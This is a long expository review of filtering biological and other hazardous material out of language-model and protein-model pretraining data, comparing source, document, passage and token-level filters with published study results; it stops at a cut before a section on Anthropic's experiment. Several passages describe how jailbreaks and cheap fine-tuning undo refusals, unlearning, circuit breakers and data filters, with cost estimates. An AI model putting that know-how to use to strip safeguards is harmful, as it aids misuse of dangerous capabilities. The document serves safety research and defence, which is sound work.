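# Filtering hazardous pretraining data by source, document or passage

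## What a hazard label attaches to, and the two errors it trades

Pretraining data filtering removes selected text from the corpus a language model first learns from, so that the model never acquires particular knowledge. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a corpus that can contain trillions of tokens. Developers mainly use safety filters to remove material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each filter relies on hazard labels, which mark the pieces of training data that contain content the developer doesn't want the model to learn.

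A hazard label can apply to a whole website, journal or data category (source level), one file or page (document level), a run of text within it (passage level) or a single token (token level). Labeling a whole journal hazardous also marks its harmless papers as hazardous. Labeling short passages instead avoids this error but can miss hazardous fragments.

### From sources to training windows

A pretraining corpus starts as a collection of sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly documented models, describes a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens in almost 10 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 8.1 trillion tokens, and academic PDFs supply nearly one trillion. The rest is program code, scientific papers, mathematical web pages and Wikipedia. By these counts, the average web page has about 840 tokens and the average PDF about 9,600. About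 12,200 PDFs in the project's collection of long texts exceed a million tokens each. A label on one document may therefore cover a few paragraphs or several books' worth of text.

The Olmo team produced the web portion of this pool by cutting 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. They discarded pages by web address, using a blocklist of spam and adult sites, and dropped whole documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English. They then cut repeated strings of 500 bytes or more from the remaining documents, which removed 14% of the text. The team was filtering for quality rather than safety, but the pipeline already works on sources, documents and passages.

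Models do not usually receive these documents one at a time. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes the common method, in which software joins the documents into one long stream, puts an end-of-text marker after each, and cuts the stream into windows of equal length regardless of where documents end. One window can hold the end of a recipe and the start of a chemistry paper. Windows are 1,024 tokens long in that project and 8,192 in the main stage of Olmo 3's training. Most documents are shorter than 2,048 tokens, according to *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), which proposes a packing method that keeps such documents whole. A thesis of 100,000 tokens would still take up about 49 windows of 2,048 tokens. Text is stored as documents, but the training procedure does not require developers to filter it by document.

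### Why developers filter before training

A developer could instead let the model learn everything and deal with the hazard afterwards. Refusal training teaches the finished model to decline dangerous requests, while unlearning adjusts its parameters to suppress hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that both come too late, because a capability is very hard to remove once the base model has it. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) or fine-tuning (a short course of further training). Existing unlearning methods fail after a few steps of fine-tuning on the suppressed subject. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, add that it can be hard to eliminate harmful content with unlearning methods without impairing other abilities.

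The problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI's summary of its own filtering study, argues that even a fully jailbroken model is little help if it never learned the dangerous material. Some developers have acted on this reasoning. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which reports filtering harmful content from pretraining, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

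The most direct evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, the study behind EleutherAI's summary. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered versions. They tested the models for proxy knowledge, meaning relatively harmless biology that stands in for dangerous biology. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after being fine-tuned on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, over as many as 10,000 steps. Earlier defences, added after training, had failed within several hundred steps.

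Other measurements make filtering look less effective. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as the proxy and removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens. Its largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Adding a standard unlearning method after the filter raised that to about 150,000. O'Brien and colleagues studied a different model size and subject, and they scored answers to exam questions rather than how well the model predicted text. Filtering slows an attacker down in both studies, but the size of the delay depends heavily on what one measures.

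Filtering also does not help when the hazardous text is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use such text, and they recommend filtering as one of several layers of defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists cost, filtering errors and damage to the dataset among its limits.

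### Collateral loss and residue

Filtering makes two kinds of error. Collateral loss is harmless text that a filter removes because it shares a unit with hazardous text. A classifier adds to this loss when it mistakes harmless text for hazardous. Residue is hazardous text that stays in the corpus after filtering. Glarou and Jaggi write that a classifier's false positives remove useful material, while its false negatives leave in hazardous documents, which the model then learns from as it would from any others.

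Two ratios track these errors:

- Precision = hazardous text removed ÷ all text removed
- Recall = hazardous text removed ÷ all hazardous text in the corpus

Much of what a low-precision filter removes is harmless, and a low-recall filter leaves much of the hazardous text in the data. Most filters use a classifier to score each unit, and the developer removes units that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous text and usually more harmless text too.

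Thresholds from different projects don't show which filter was stricter, because each classifier has its own scale. Chen and colleagues, working at Anthropic, set the threshold at 0.939 for their classifier of weapons-related documents. At that setting, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%, and harmless abilities did not drop significantly. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the smaller, higher-quality collection used for the last stage of training. Glarou and Jaggi ranked documents and removed them from the top until they had used up a token budget, instead of setting a fixed score.

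Precision also depends on which documents are tested. O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist of 6,178 biological terms and flagged any document that contained at least two. The list caught 98% of the target documents in both test sets. Its precision was 58% on the first set and 44% on the second, which added ordinary web documents.

Those percentages count documents, and percentages of tokens can be quite different. A filter may be right about every document it removes and still discard a lot of harmless text, because hazardous documents are seldom hazardous throughout. In Rathi and Radford's corpus, only about half the tokens in the documents flagged as medical were themselves medical. Any report of precision or recall therefore needs to specify the unit, such as documents or tokens.

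Even a perfect score on both ratios would not guarantee that the model lacks the unwanted capability, because recall is measured against labels that are only an approximation. Rathi and Radford train their classifiers to recognise text *about* the unwanted subject, as a proxy for text that *improves* the model at it, and they accept that the classifiers may miss some influential text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

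### Reading, deciding and removing

A developer who "filters documents" still has to choose how much text the classifier reads at once, what rule turns its scores into a decision, and how much text the decision removes. The developer can make each choice separately, but discussions of filtering often conflate them.

The second stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter scored long documents in passages but removed them whole. Their classifier can take in at most 8,192 tokens, so they split longer documents into chunks, scored each chunk, and removed the entire document if any chunk passed the threshold. A 100,000-token thesis would make at least 13 chunks, and a single high score would remove all of them. Other rules for combining scores would treat the same thesis differently.

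Olmo 3's filter for personal data went further in this direction. One language model read the first page of each PDF and looked for sensitive personal details. A smaller one read the first 5,000 characters to identify the type of document, so that the filter would keep a published paper with its authors' names but delete a bank statement. The team combined the two results using a set of rules, then kept or deleted the whole file, however long it was. Chen and colleagues tested a method that reads even smaller pieces. It matches a list of hazardous names and scores each document by how densely they occur.

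Rathi and Radford filter single tokens, but their classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The labels used to train such a classifier can be coarser than single tokens. In one experiment, Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole documents or sentences, then gave every token the label of its document or sentence. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels identified medical tokens only slightly less well than classifiers trained on token labels.

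After detecting hazardous text, a developer can choose whether to remove or redact it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering "to detect, remove, or redact content", covering personal data and sexual material. Redaction replaces a passage with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the document, so a developer can adopt it without changing how the classifier processes text.

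Separating the choice of how much text to read from the choice of how much to delete makes it easier to see why a filter failed. Suppose a thesis has an innocuous first page and a hazardous appendix. A filter that reads only the first page will miss the appendix. Deleting in smaller units won't help, because nothing has flagged the appendix, so the filter has to read more of the document. If the classifier does flag the appendix but the filter deletes the whole thesis, the harmless chapters are lost too. A more accurate classifier would not save them, but deleting less of the thesis would.

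### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and they are small enough to follow by hand. A corpus of 1,000,000 tokens has three parts:

- A journal holds 100 papers of 5,000 tokens each. Ten of the papers are half hazardous, which makes 25,000 hazardous tokens.
- One thesis runs to 100,000 tokens, of which 2,000 are hazardous.
- There are 400 web pages of 1,000 tokens each. Four of them contain 250 hazardous tokens apiece, or 1,000 in all.

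Hazardous text comes to 28,000 tokens, or 2.8% of the corpus. The table compares four filters, with precision and recall counted in tokens.

| Filter | Tokens removed | Harmless tokens lost | Hazardous tokens left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drop the journal | 500,000 | 475,000 | 3,000 | 5% | 89% |
| Drop documents at least half hazardous | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 89% |
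| Drop any document with hazardous text | 154,000 | 126,000 | 0 | 18% | 100% |
| Remove passages, at 90% precision and 90% recall | 28,000 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 90% | 90% |

Dropping the journal and dropping the half-hazardous documents remove the same 25,000 hazardous tokens, all of them in the ten papers. Judging the papers one by one cuts the loss of harmless text to a nineteenth, but still leaves the 3,000 hazardous tokens in the thesis and the web pages.

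A stricter document rule drops every document that contains any hazardous text. It removes the last 3,000 hazardous tokens, but also another 101,000 harmless ones, about 34 for each hazardous token. The thesis alone accounts for 98,000 of the harmless tokens. The reading unit, classifier and removal unit can stay the same as under the half-hazardous rule, since only the decision rule changes.

The passage filter removes 25,200 of the 28,000 hazardous tokens. Its precision is 90%, so it also removes 2,800 harmless tokens, one forty-fifth as many as the strict document rule removes. It leaves 2,800 hazardous tokens in the data, only slightly fewer than remain after dropping the journal.

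The comparison somewhat favors the three coarser filters over the passage filter, because they make no mistakes in this example and real document classifiers do. If the strict document rule missed one of the ten hazardous papers, 2,500 hazardous tokens would stay in the corpus.

A developer could reduce the passage filter's residue by lowering its threshold. If recall rose to 99% and precision fell to 50%, the filter would leave 280 hazardous tokens and remove 27,720 harmless ones, slightly more than the half-hazardous document rule removes. The residue would shrink tenfold even though the unit stayed the same size. Finer units reduce the harmless text removed with each correct detection, but they do not by themselves remove residue, which depends on how much of the hazardous text the filter finds.

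The two filters also leave different kinds of hazardous text, though nearly the same number of tokens. The half-hazardous document rule leaves 3,000 tokens, which are the thesis's hazardous section and the four web pages' hazardous passages, all complete and in their original setting. The passage filter at 90% recall leaves 2,800. If it misses text evenly, these are scattered over all 15 affected documents, with about 250 tokens in each of the ten papers, 200 in the thesis and 25 on each of the four web pages.

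## The case for excluding whole sources

In the invented corpus, dropping the journal wasted more text than any other filter, but it was the only filter that a developer could apply without reading any papers. The developer needs only the journal's name and a rule for matching it.

The case for filtering by source rests on its simplicity. Looking up a name takes almost no computation, whereas a classifier has to process the text. Two people who apply the same list to the same corpus will remove the same documents, so an auditor can check the work without running a model. The list works equally well on papers that are scanned, written in Hungarian or full of unfamiliar jargon, any of which a classifier trained on ordinary English prose might miss. It also covers papers that a listed journal has yet to publish.

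Excluding whole sources also avoids the need to find the dangerous passages. Finding them takes expertise, since a hazardous step can look like routine laboratory detail, and a file of correctly labeled passages would help an attacker much more than a list of journal names would.

A source rule's precision is the share of text in the listed sources that is hazardous, and its recall depends on how much hazardous text appears elsewhere. Source rules therefore work well when hazardous text is concentrated in a few sources that contain little else.

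### Blocking by web address

A web crawl records the address of every page. Filtering software extracts the domain, such as example.org, from the address and drops the page if that domain is on a blocklist. An entry can also name a subdomain or a folder, so a developer can block one department's pages and keep the rest of a university's site. Olmo 3's blocklist of spam and adult sites matched addresses in this way.

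Many publishers have since given developers another kind of list by using robots.txt, the file that tells automated crawlers which pages of a site they may visit, to block AI companies. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) traced this history for the domains that lost the most documents. Some were blocking ByteDance's crawler as early as 2021. OpenAI's crawler began to appear in the files in mid-2023, and those of other large companies followed within a year. By April 2024, honoring these restrictions would have removed 5–7% of the tokens in three older web corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma).

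Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and its crawler obeyed each site's robots.txt only as it stood on the day of the visit. Developers of newer corpora therefore apply recent robots.txt files to old pages. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of openly documented models, applied this filter to two large web collections, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and it removed more tokens in English than in other languages. Fan and colleagues did the same to a related corpus, FineWeb-Edu, dropping pages from sites that blocked all crawlers, or any of eleven named AI crawlers, as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens.

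These lists exist to respect publishers' wishes, but a developer could use the same software to exclude a list of hazardous sources. Fan and colleagues found it hard to tell document by document which text was permissible, because sites copy from one another, and they call following robots.txt "the most practical and enforceable approach available". That difficulty is also a reason to filter hazardous material by web address.

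### Withholding a list of papers

Developers can filter scientific literature by journal or by paper. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) proposed filtering by paper. They had watched students with no scientific training use chatbots for an hour to investigate how someone might cause a pandemic, and the researchers were alarmed by the answers. They proposed that biosecurity experts identify the publications most relevant to causing mass death, and that developers remove those publications "and related online information" from their training data. Most of the publications would come from virology, with some from synthetic biology and bacteriology.

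Developers can exclude individual documents by title without reading them. Experts read the papers once and list the ones to remove, and every developer can then match titles against that list. Soice and colleagues estimated that removing under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. They call the estimate preliminary and do not show how they made it.

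That estimate does not apply to whole journals. A ban on virology journals would also remove their vaccine and surveillance papers, and it would still miss hazardous work published elsewhere. For example, the 2012 experiments on the transmission of H5N1 influenza between ferrets appeared in *Science* and *Nature*, which no developer is likely to drop. A list of individual papers avoids both problems, but someone has to keep adding new work to it. The "related online information" is even harder to exclude, because a blog post explaining a paper does not share its title.

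Soice and colleagues accepted that models trained this way would be less useful to researchers in the affected fields. In 2023 they regarded any contributions models might make to that research as distant and theoretical, but that judgment quickly became outdated.

### Removing viral proteins as a category

The fullest test of removing a whole category of data comes from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and these models learn by filling in hidden letters. Developers already filter these models' training data by category. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, a related model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus).

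In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues. They trained models with the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data from UniRef50, a public database with one representative from each group of similar proteins. They built four filters, from broadest to narrowest, each removing everything that the narrower ones remove.

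| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The team trained every model on about 315 billion tokens and compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size on three tasks. The models filled in hidden amino acids in proteins they had not seen, ranked mutations by how much they change a protein's function or stability, and supplied the signals for predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

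The next table gives the results on viral proteins for the first two tasks. Prediction error is in nats, the usual unit. The mutation score is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the model ranks mutations exactly as laboratory measurements do.

| Parameters | Added error, tier 1 | Further error from tier 0 | Change in mutation score, tier 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
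| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.0121 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.0362 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.0855 | −0.124 |

An extra 0.173 nats means the largest model gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on average. The changes in mutation score are statistically significant only at the two largest model sizes. On the folding task, the 3-billion-parameter model's precision on viral proteins fell by 2.8 percentage points.

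Filtering hardly reduced performance on non-viral proteins. Prediction error on them stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every model size, and folding predictions improved slightly at the two largest sizes. The filter was selective even though 82% of the sequences in tier 0 were non-viral sequences that resembled viral ones.

Filtering reduced viral performance more in larger models because the filtered models improved less with size on viral proteins than the unfiltered ones did. Between the smallest and largest models, the viral mutation score rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with tier 1. On non-viral proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

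However, the added error was uneven across viruses, and the filter had the least effect on some of those that a biosecurity team would worry about most. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 77.5% of the added error in the largest tier-1 model. The unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins best, so filtering had the most room to raise error there. At 650 million parameters, error rose by 0.361 nats on human-infecting viruses outside the official biosecurity control lists, but by only 0.070 on listed pathogens other than influenza A and 0.008 on influenza A.

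Widening the filter brought diminishing returns at that size. Tier 0 removes 42 times as many sequences as tier 3 but raised the added error only from 0.102 to 0.161 nats. In the table, the further error from tier 0 more than doubled between the two largest models, which suggests that wide filters matter more as models grow.

Maiwald and colleagues then tried to undo the filter by fine-tuning the models on the viral proteins it had removed. Even the largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after 12–20 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, which costs $47–79 at $4 an hour. Smaller models cost less, with the 650-million-parameter model at about $15 on the same assumptions. These prices exclude the work of finding and preparing the data, which is easy for proteins because most protein data is public.

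A user could recover part of the lost ability without any viral data. When the team fine-tuned the largest tier-0 model only on measurements of non-viral mutations, its viral mutation score rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model, which also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the filter as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with a suitable dataset could also undo O'Brien and colleagues' document filter for less than $100, so low durability is not limited to category filters. Maiwald and colleagues' own results come from one training run per model and one model design, and they measure skill with viral proteins, which is only an indirect measure of the ability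 to cause harm.

### Why prose is harder to sort

Protein databases suit category filters unusually well. Unlike web pages and journal articles, each database entry includes a number that identifies the organism the protein came from, so the filter can look up whether the protein is viral.

Even with these labels, the team had to make corrections by hand. Nine entries on the control lists had no automatic match in the taxonomy, one match was false, and three hantaviruses that cause human disease had no human host on record. The "human-infecting" category was also broad, because the team excluded a whole family if any virus in it had a recorded human host.

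The larger difference is in how knowledge spreads. A news story about influenza does not normally contain the virus's protein sequences, so deleting the database entries removes most of what a protein model could learn about them. But people quote, summarize, translate and teach from a virology paper, and a language model can learn the same fact from any of those versions. In the protein study, filtering out some virus families had little effect on a 650-million-parameter model's performance on the remaining families, so skill with one family depended mostly on data from that family. Prose on neighboring subjects overlaps far more, so a model can learn about a hazard from related documents, and it loses more knowledge of related subjects when a developer removes the hazardous ones.

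### Controlling biological data set by set

The $80 recovery was possible because anyone can download the excluded proteins. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, want to control some data before it becomes public. They propose five biosecurity data levels, which echo the biosafety levels of laboratories in name only:

- Level 0 covers almost all biological data and carries no restrictions.
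- Level 1 covers data that would teach a model the general patterns of eukaryote-infecting viruses, such as their genome sequences and protein structures.
- Level 2 covers data on properties such as host range and environmental stability, for virus families likely to cause pandemics in animals.
- Level 3 covers transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures, for families likely to infect humans.
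- Level 4 covers variants with enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, for families likely to cause human pandemics.

The unit here is a type of data about a group of viruses, such as laboratory measurements of immune evasion in families that infect humans, rather than a journal or paper. The levels also apply only to newly created data, so they would not remove anything from an existing corpus. At level 1, data providers would manage access and keep logs. At levels 3 and 4, approved researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment and could take out only checked results.

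The main attraction of a blocklist is that people can apply it without much judgment, and the proposal shares this advantage. Bloomfield and colleagues want a new Pathogen Data Board to write objective rules that specify the virus families, data types and quantities covered. Lead scientists would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a committee would review the decision.

The scheme assumes that data teaches a model mainly what the data is about. The protein study supports this, since filtering mostly affected the model's performance on the families that were removed. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict how well a virus will function using only sequences, not the laboratory measurements that the upper levels restrict. If large amounts of ordinary sequence data are enough, the levels would restrict the wrong datasets, and Bloomfield and colleagues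 say the levels would need revision.

Some control of this kind has fairly broad support. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that a group of that size backs the framework. A related article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), proposes that governments and funders restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data and reassess the restrictions regularly. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode with one of the proposal's authors, estimates the restricted share at 1%.

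One worry is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak. This depends on officials recognizing the outbreak quickly, because sharing data matters most early on.

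### What models lose when publishers leave

Publishers' opt-outs provide a rough measure of how much performance a model loses when whole sources of prose are excluded. Fan and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with and without the sites that had opted out. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the model trained without those sites averaged 42.8%, so the exclusion caused no measurable drop in the average score. However, the second model did worse on facts drawn from tables and lists, and it was easier to fool with falsified claims.

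The researchers then also removed 1,158 news publishers' domains, which cut the corpus by about another 4%. The average score was 42.6%. Scores did not drop even on questions about political claims and recently changed facts, where news should help most.

In biomedicine, however, excluding sources lowered accuracy. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without text from nine medical domains. These included the research publishers BioMed Central and JAMA Network and popular sites such as WebMD. On PubMedQA, a test built from biomedical research papers, accuracy was 63.0% with the medical domains and 61.4% without them. On claims about public health and science, it was 46.9% with them and 44.5% without.

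These differences are small, but adding news or mathematics sites instead changed the first score by only 0.2 points and the second by at most 1.1. The PubMedQA gain did not appear in a shorter experiment with 100 billion tokens in total. The models were also small, and larger ones might have learned more from the missing publishers. The experiment can't separate the effect of research journals from that of health advice sites, which a biosecurity filter would treat very differently.

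### The copies that remain

The main objection to source rules is that other sources repeat the same knowledge. A lecturer puts a paper's method on a slide, a journalist describes it, and an examiner turns it into a question. Blocking the journal that published the paper leaves the slide, the article and the question in the corpus.

Fan and colleagues found that much of a site's text can remain in a corpus after the site is excluded, even counting only word-for-word copies. Documents that shared a long verbatim passage with a *New York Times* article made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the corpus without the opted-out sites, so about three-quarters of the matches remained. Many came from other sites, including personal blogs, that had republished the newspaper's text. For the health news site Medical Xpress, about nine-tenths remained, partly because the site republishes material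 from elsewhere. Counting paraphrases would add to both figures.

The same copying helps explain why excluding news left scores unchanged. Fan and colleagues attribute the result to republished articles and to other sources that carry the same facts. When a source's contents are available elsewhere, excluding it causes little collateral loss, but it also fails to keep those contents out of the training data.

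Hazardous knowledge is probably harder to replace from other sources than news, but easier than specialist research. Background virology appears in so many textbooks and courses that a source rule will barely reduce what a model learns about it, while an unusual laboratory method may appear almost nowhere outside a handful of papers. The biomedical results weakly suggest that research knowledge is harder to replace than news, which would make source rules more effective against it but also more harmful to legitimate users.

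Defenders of source rules can reply that a blocklist does not need to catch everything. It can remove a few dense sources with little effort before a classifier searches the rest for lectures, news stories and exam questions. In the invented corpus, dropping the journal halves the text the classifier must process and removes 89% of the hazardous tokens, even if the classifier later performs badly.

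Once the first layer deletes a source, later layers can't restore its harmless documents, which made up 95% of the invented journal. A developer can avoid this loss by using the list to select documents for inspection, much as O'Brien and colleagues ran a low-compute keyword blocklist ahead of their classifier. The list still covers every new paper from a suspect journal, but the harmless papers are kept only if a later layer can judge each one individually.

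## The case for judging one document at a time

Judging each document by its content rather than its publisher spares a suspect journal's harmless papers and can catch copies of hazardous ones on other sites. Documents are also convenient to judge because their authors meant them to be read whole. A sentence about growing a virus might come from a vaccine plant's safety manual or from a weapons protocol, and the surrounding pages usually show which. Some texts are hazardous only as a whole, because they put individually harmless steps in the right order. A biologist checking a filter can read a removed paper and decide whether the filter was right, but often couldn't do the same for a single sentence without its context.

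Document labels are easy to get because experts and databases already sort papers by subject. Deleting a whole document also leaves no gaps in the remaining text, so the model never trains on a paragraph that depends on a missing one. Several teams have tested document filters by training models from scratch, a test few proposals for source lists have undergone.

### Building a two-stage filter

O'Brien and colleagues have published the most detailed account of such a filter. They started with labels other researchers had made for WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The test comes with 24,453 papers on the target subjects, including those its questions draw on, and 66,360 on general biology.

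To build its blocklist, the team gave 15,231 of the target papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and asked it to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The team then asked the model whether each term was, on its own, relevant to biological risk, and dropped any term that appeared too often in the general biology papers. Some of the 6,178 remaining terms are still broad, such as "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine".

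The two-term rule flagged 8.42% of the 410 million web documents in the main training stage and 9.36% of the 89 million documents in the annealing stage, a shorter final stage that uses more scientific and instructional text.

A developer can delete the flagged documents or pass them to a classifier for a second check. For the classifier, the team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, to estimate the probability that a text contains the target knowledge. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might not detect the same knowledge elsewhere, so they had another Llama model rewrite each target paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged. The final training set had 198,184 documents, about a third of them hazardous.

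The team trained models with two main versions of the filter:

- The strong filter deletes every flagged document in both stages of training.
- The weak filter does the same in the main stage, but in the annealing stage it deletes only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejects. This lowers the share of annealing documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

Even when the team used the classifier in both stages, the whole filtering process took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About two-thirds of that went to generating and labeling examples with Llama. Running the classifier over the flagged documents took only about 0.25% as much computation as training, because the blocklist had flagged less than 10% of the corpus.

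### How accurate the blocklist was

The blocklist's recall of 98% and precision of 44–58% come from labeled test sets. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure either figure on the training corpus, because labeling enough of it would have been too much work.

The recall figure is little evidence of how well the filter works on ordinary web pages. Most of the hazardous test documents were papers from the collection that supplied the blocklist's terms, or rewrites of those papers. The only web pages in the test sets were ones the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not have missed any of them. A page that describes a hazardous method in everyday language, with fewer than two listed terms, would pass the filter and would not appear in the test.

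Precision on web pages was also much lower than 44%. Llama classified about 8,500 of the 75,000 flagged pages, or 11%, as containing the target knowledge. If those pages are typical and Llama's labels are right, nearly nine in ten web documents the blocklist deleted in the main stage were harmless.

### Results on the 6.9-billion-parameter models

Models can often guess the answers in WMDP-Bio, which makes it harder to measure what they know. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the answer choices without the questions, and all three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. Removing those left 868 questions for a harder multiple-choice test. The team also ran a second test, in which the model rates how likely each answer is on its own, without seeing the choices side by side, and the highest-rated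 answer counts as its choice.

The general score in the table averages results from MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and three tests of commonsense reasoning and reading.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Proxy average | MMLU | General average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
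| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 43.91% | 57.37% |

All the filters lowered the average score for proxy knowledge to about 30%. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they rated each answer separately. They stayed well above chance on the multiple-choice test, so they may have kept some relevant knowledge or found other ways to guess.

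The filtered models might also have done worse because the filter had removed multiple-choice practice material. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The weakly filtered model had a higher general average than the unfiltered one, but nearly all the gain came from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. Without that test, the average is 59.2% for the weakly filtered model and 59.0% for the unfiltered one, so the gain doesn't show that filtering improves a model.

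O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much harmless text hurt the model so little, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. Their results on general tests support that conclusion for broad abilities. But a model could lose much of its knowledge of virology or public health without much change in its average score on those tests.

### Trying to put the knowledge back

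O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning test was demanding. They trained the models on the 24,453 target papers twice, for a total of 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps, and the exam questions came from those same papers. All the models improved, but the filtered ones remained noticeably below the unfiltered baseline.

Circuit breaking is a defense added after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up. It initially did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test, but a small amount of fine-tuning on the target papers undid it, as did even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores did not rise after the same Wikipedia fine-tuning.

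For the 2026 conference version of the study, O'Brien and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on documents that the filter had removed, using the 80,000 annealing documents that the classifier had scored as most hazardous (about 150 million tokens). These raised test scores less than the same amount of text from the target papers did. However, the comparison favored the target papers, and the team expects the gap to shrink if an attacker has everything the filter removed.

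The team describes its models as resistant to tampering but not immune, and says 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, and the team's own attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The team argues that an attacker would have more trouble finding good data than running more steps. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect than this harmless proxy. The team did not test how much data an attacker would need, or of what quality.

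O'Brien and colleagues give several other limits:

- **Model strength.** They stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scores 72%, so the filter may work differently on stronger models.
- **Type of test.** The models answered exam questions about text. The team didn't test whether filtering makes it harder to carry out a dangerous project, or how it affects models that also handle images.
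- **Definition of the hazard.** They adopted WMDP's choice of subjects and did not try to settle which dual-use knowledge a real model should have.
- **Type of behavior.** Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents. It works less well for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. In the team's tests of another group's models, the one trained without toxic and harmful text was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt.

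### Anthropic's experiment

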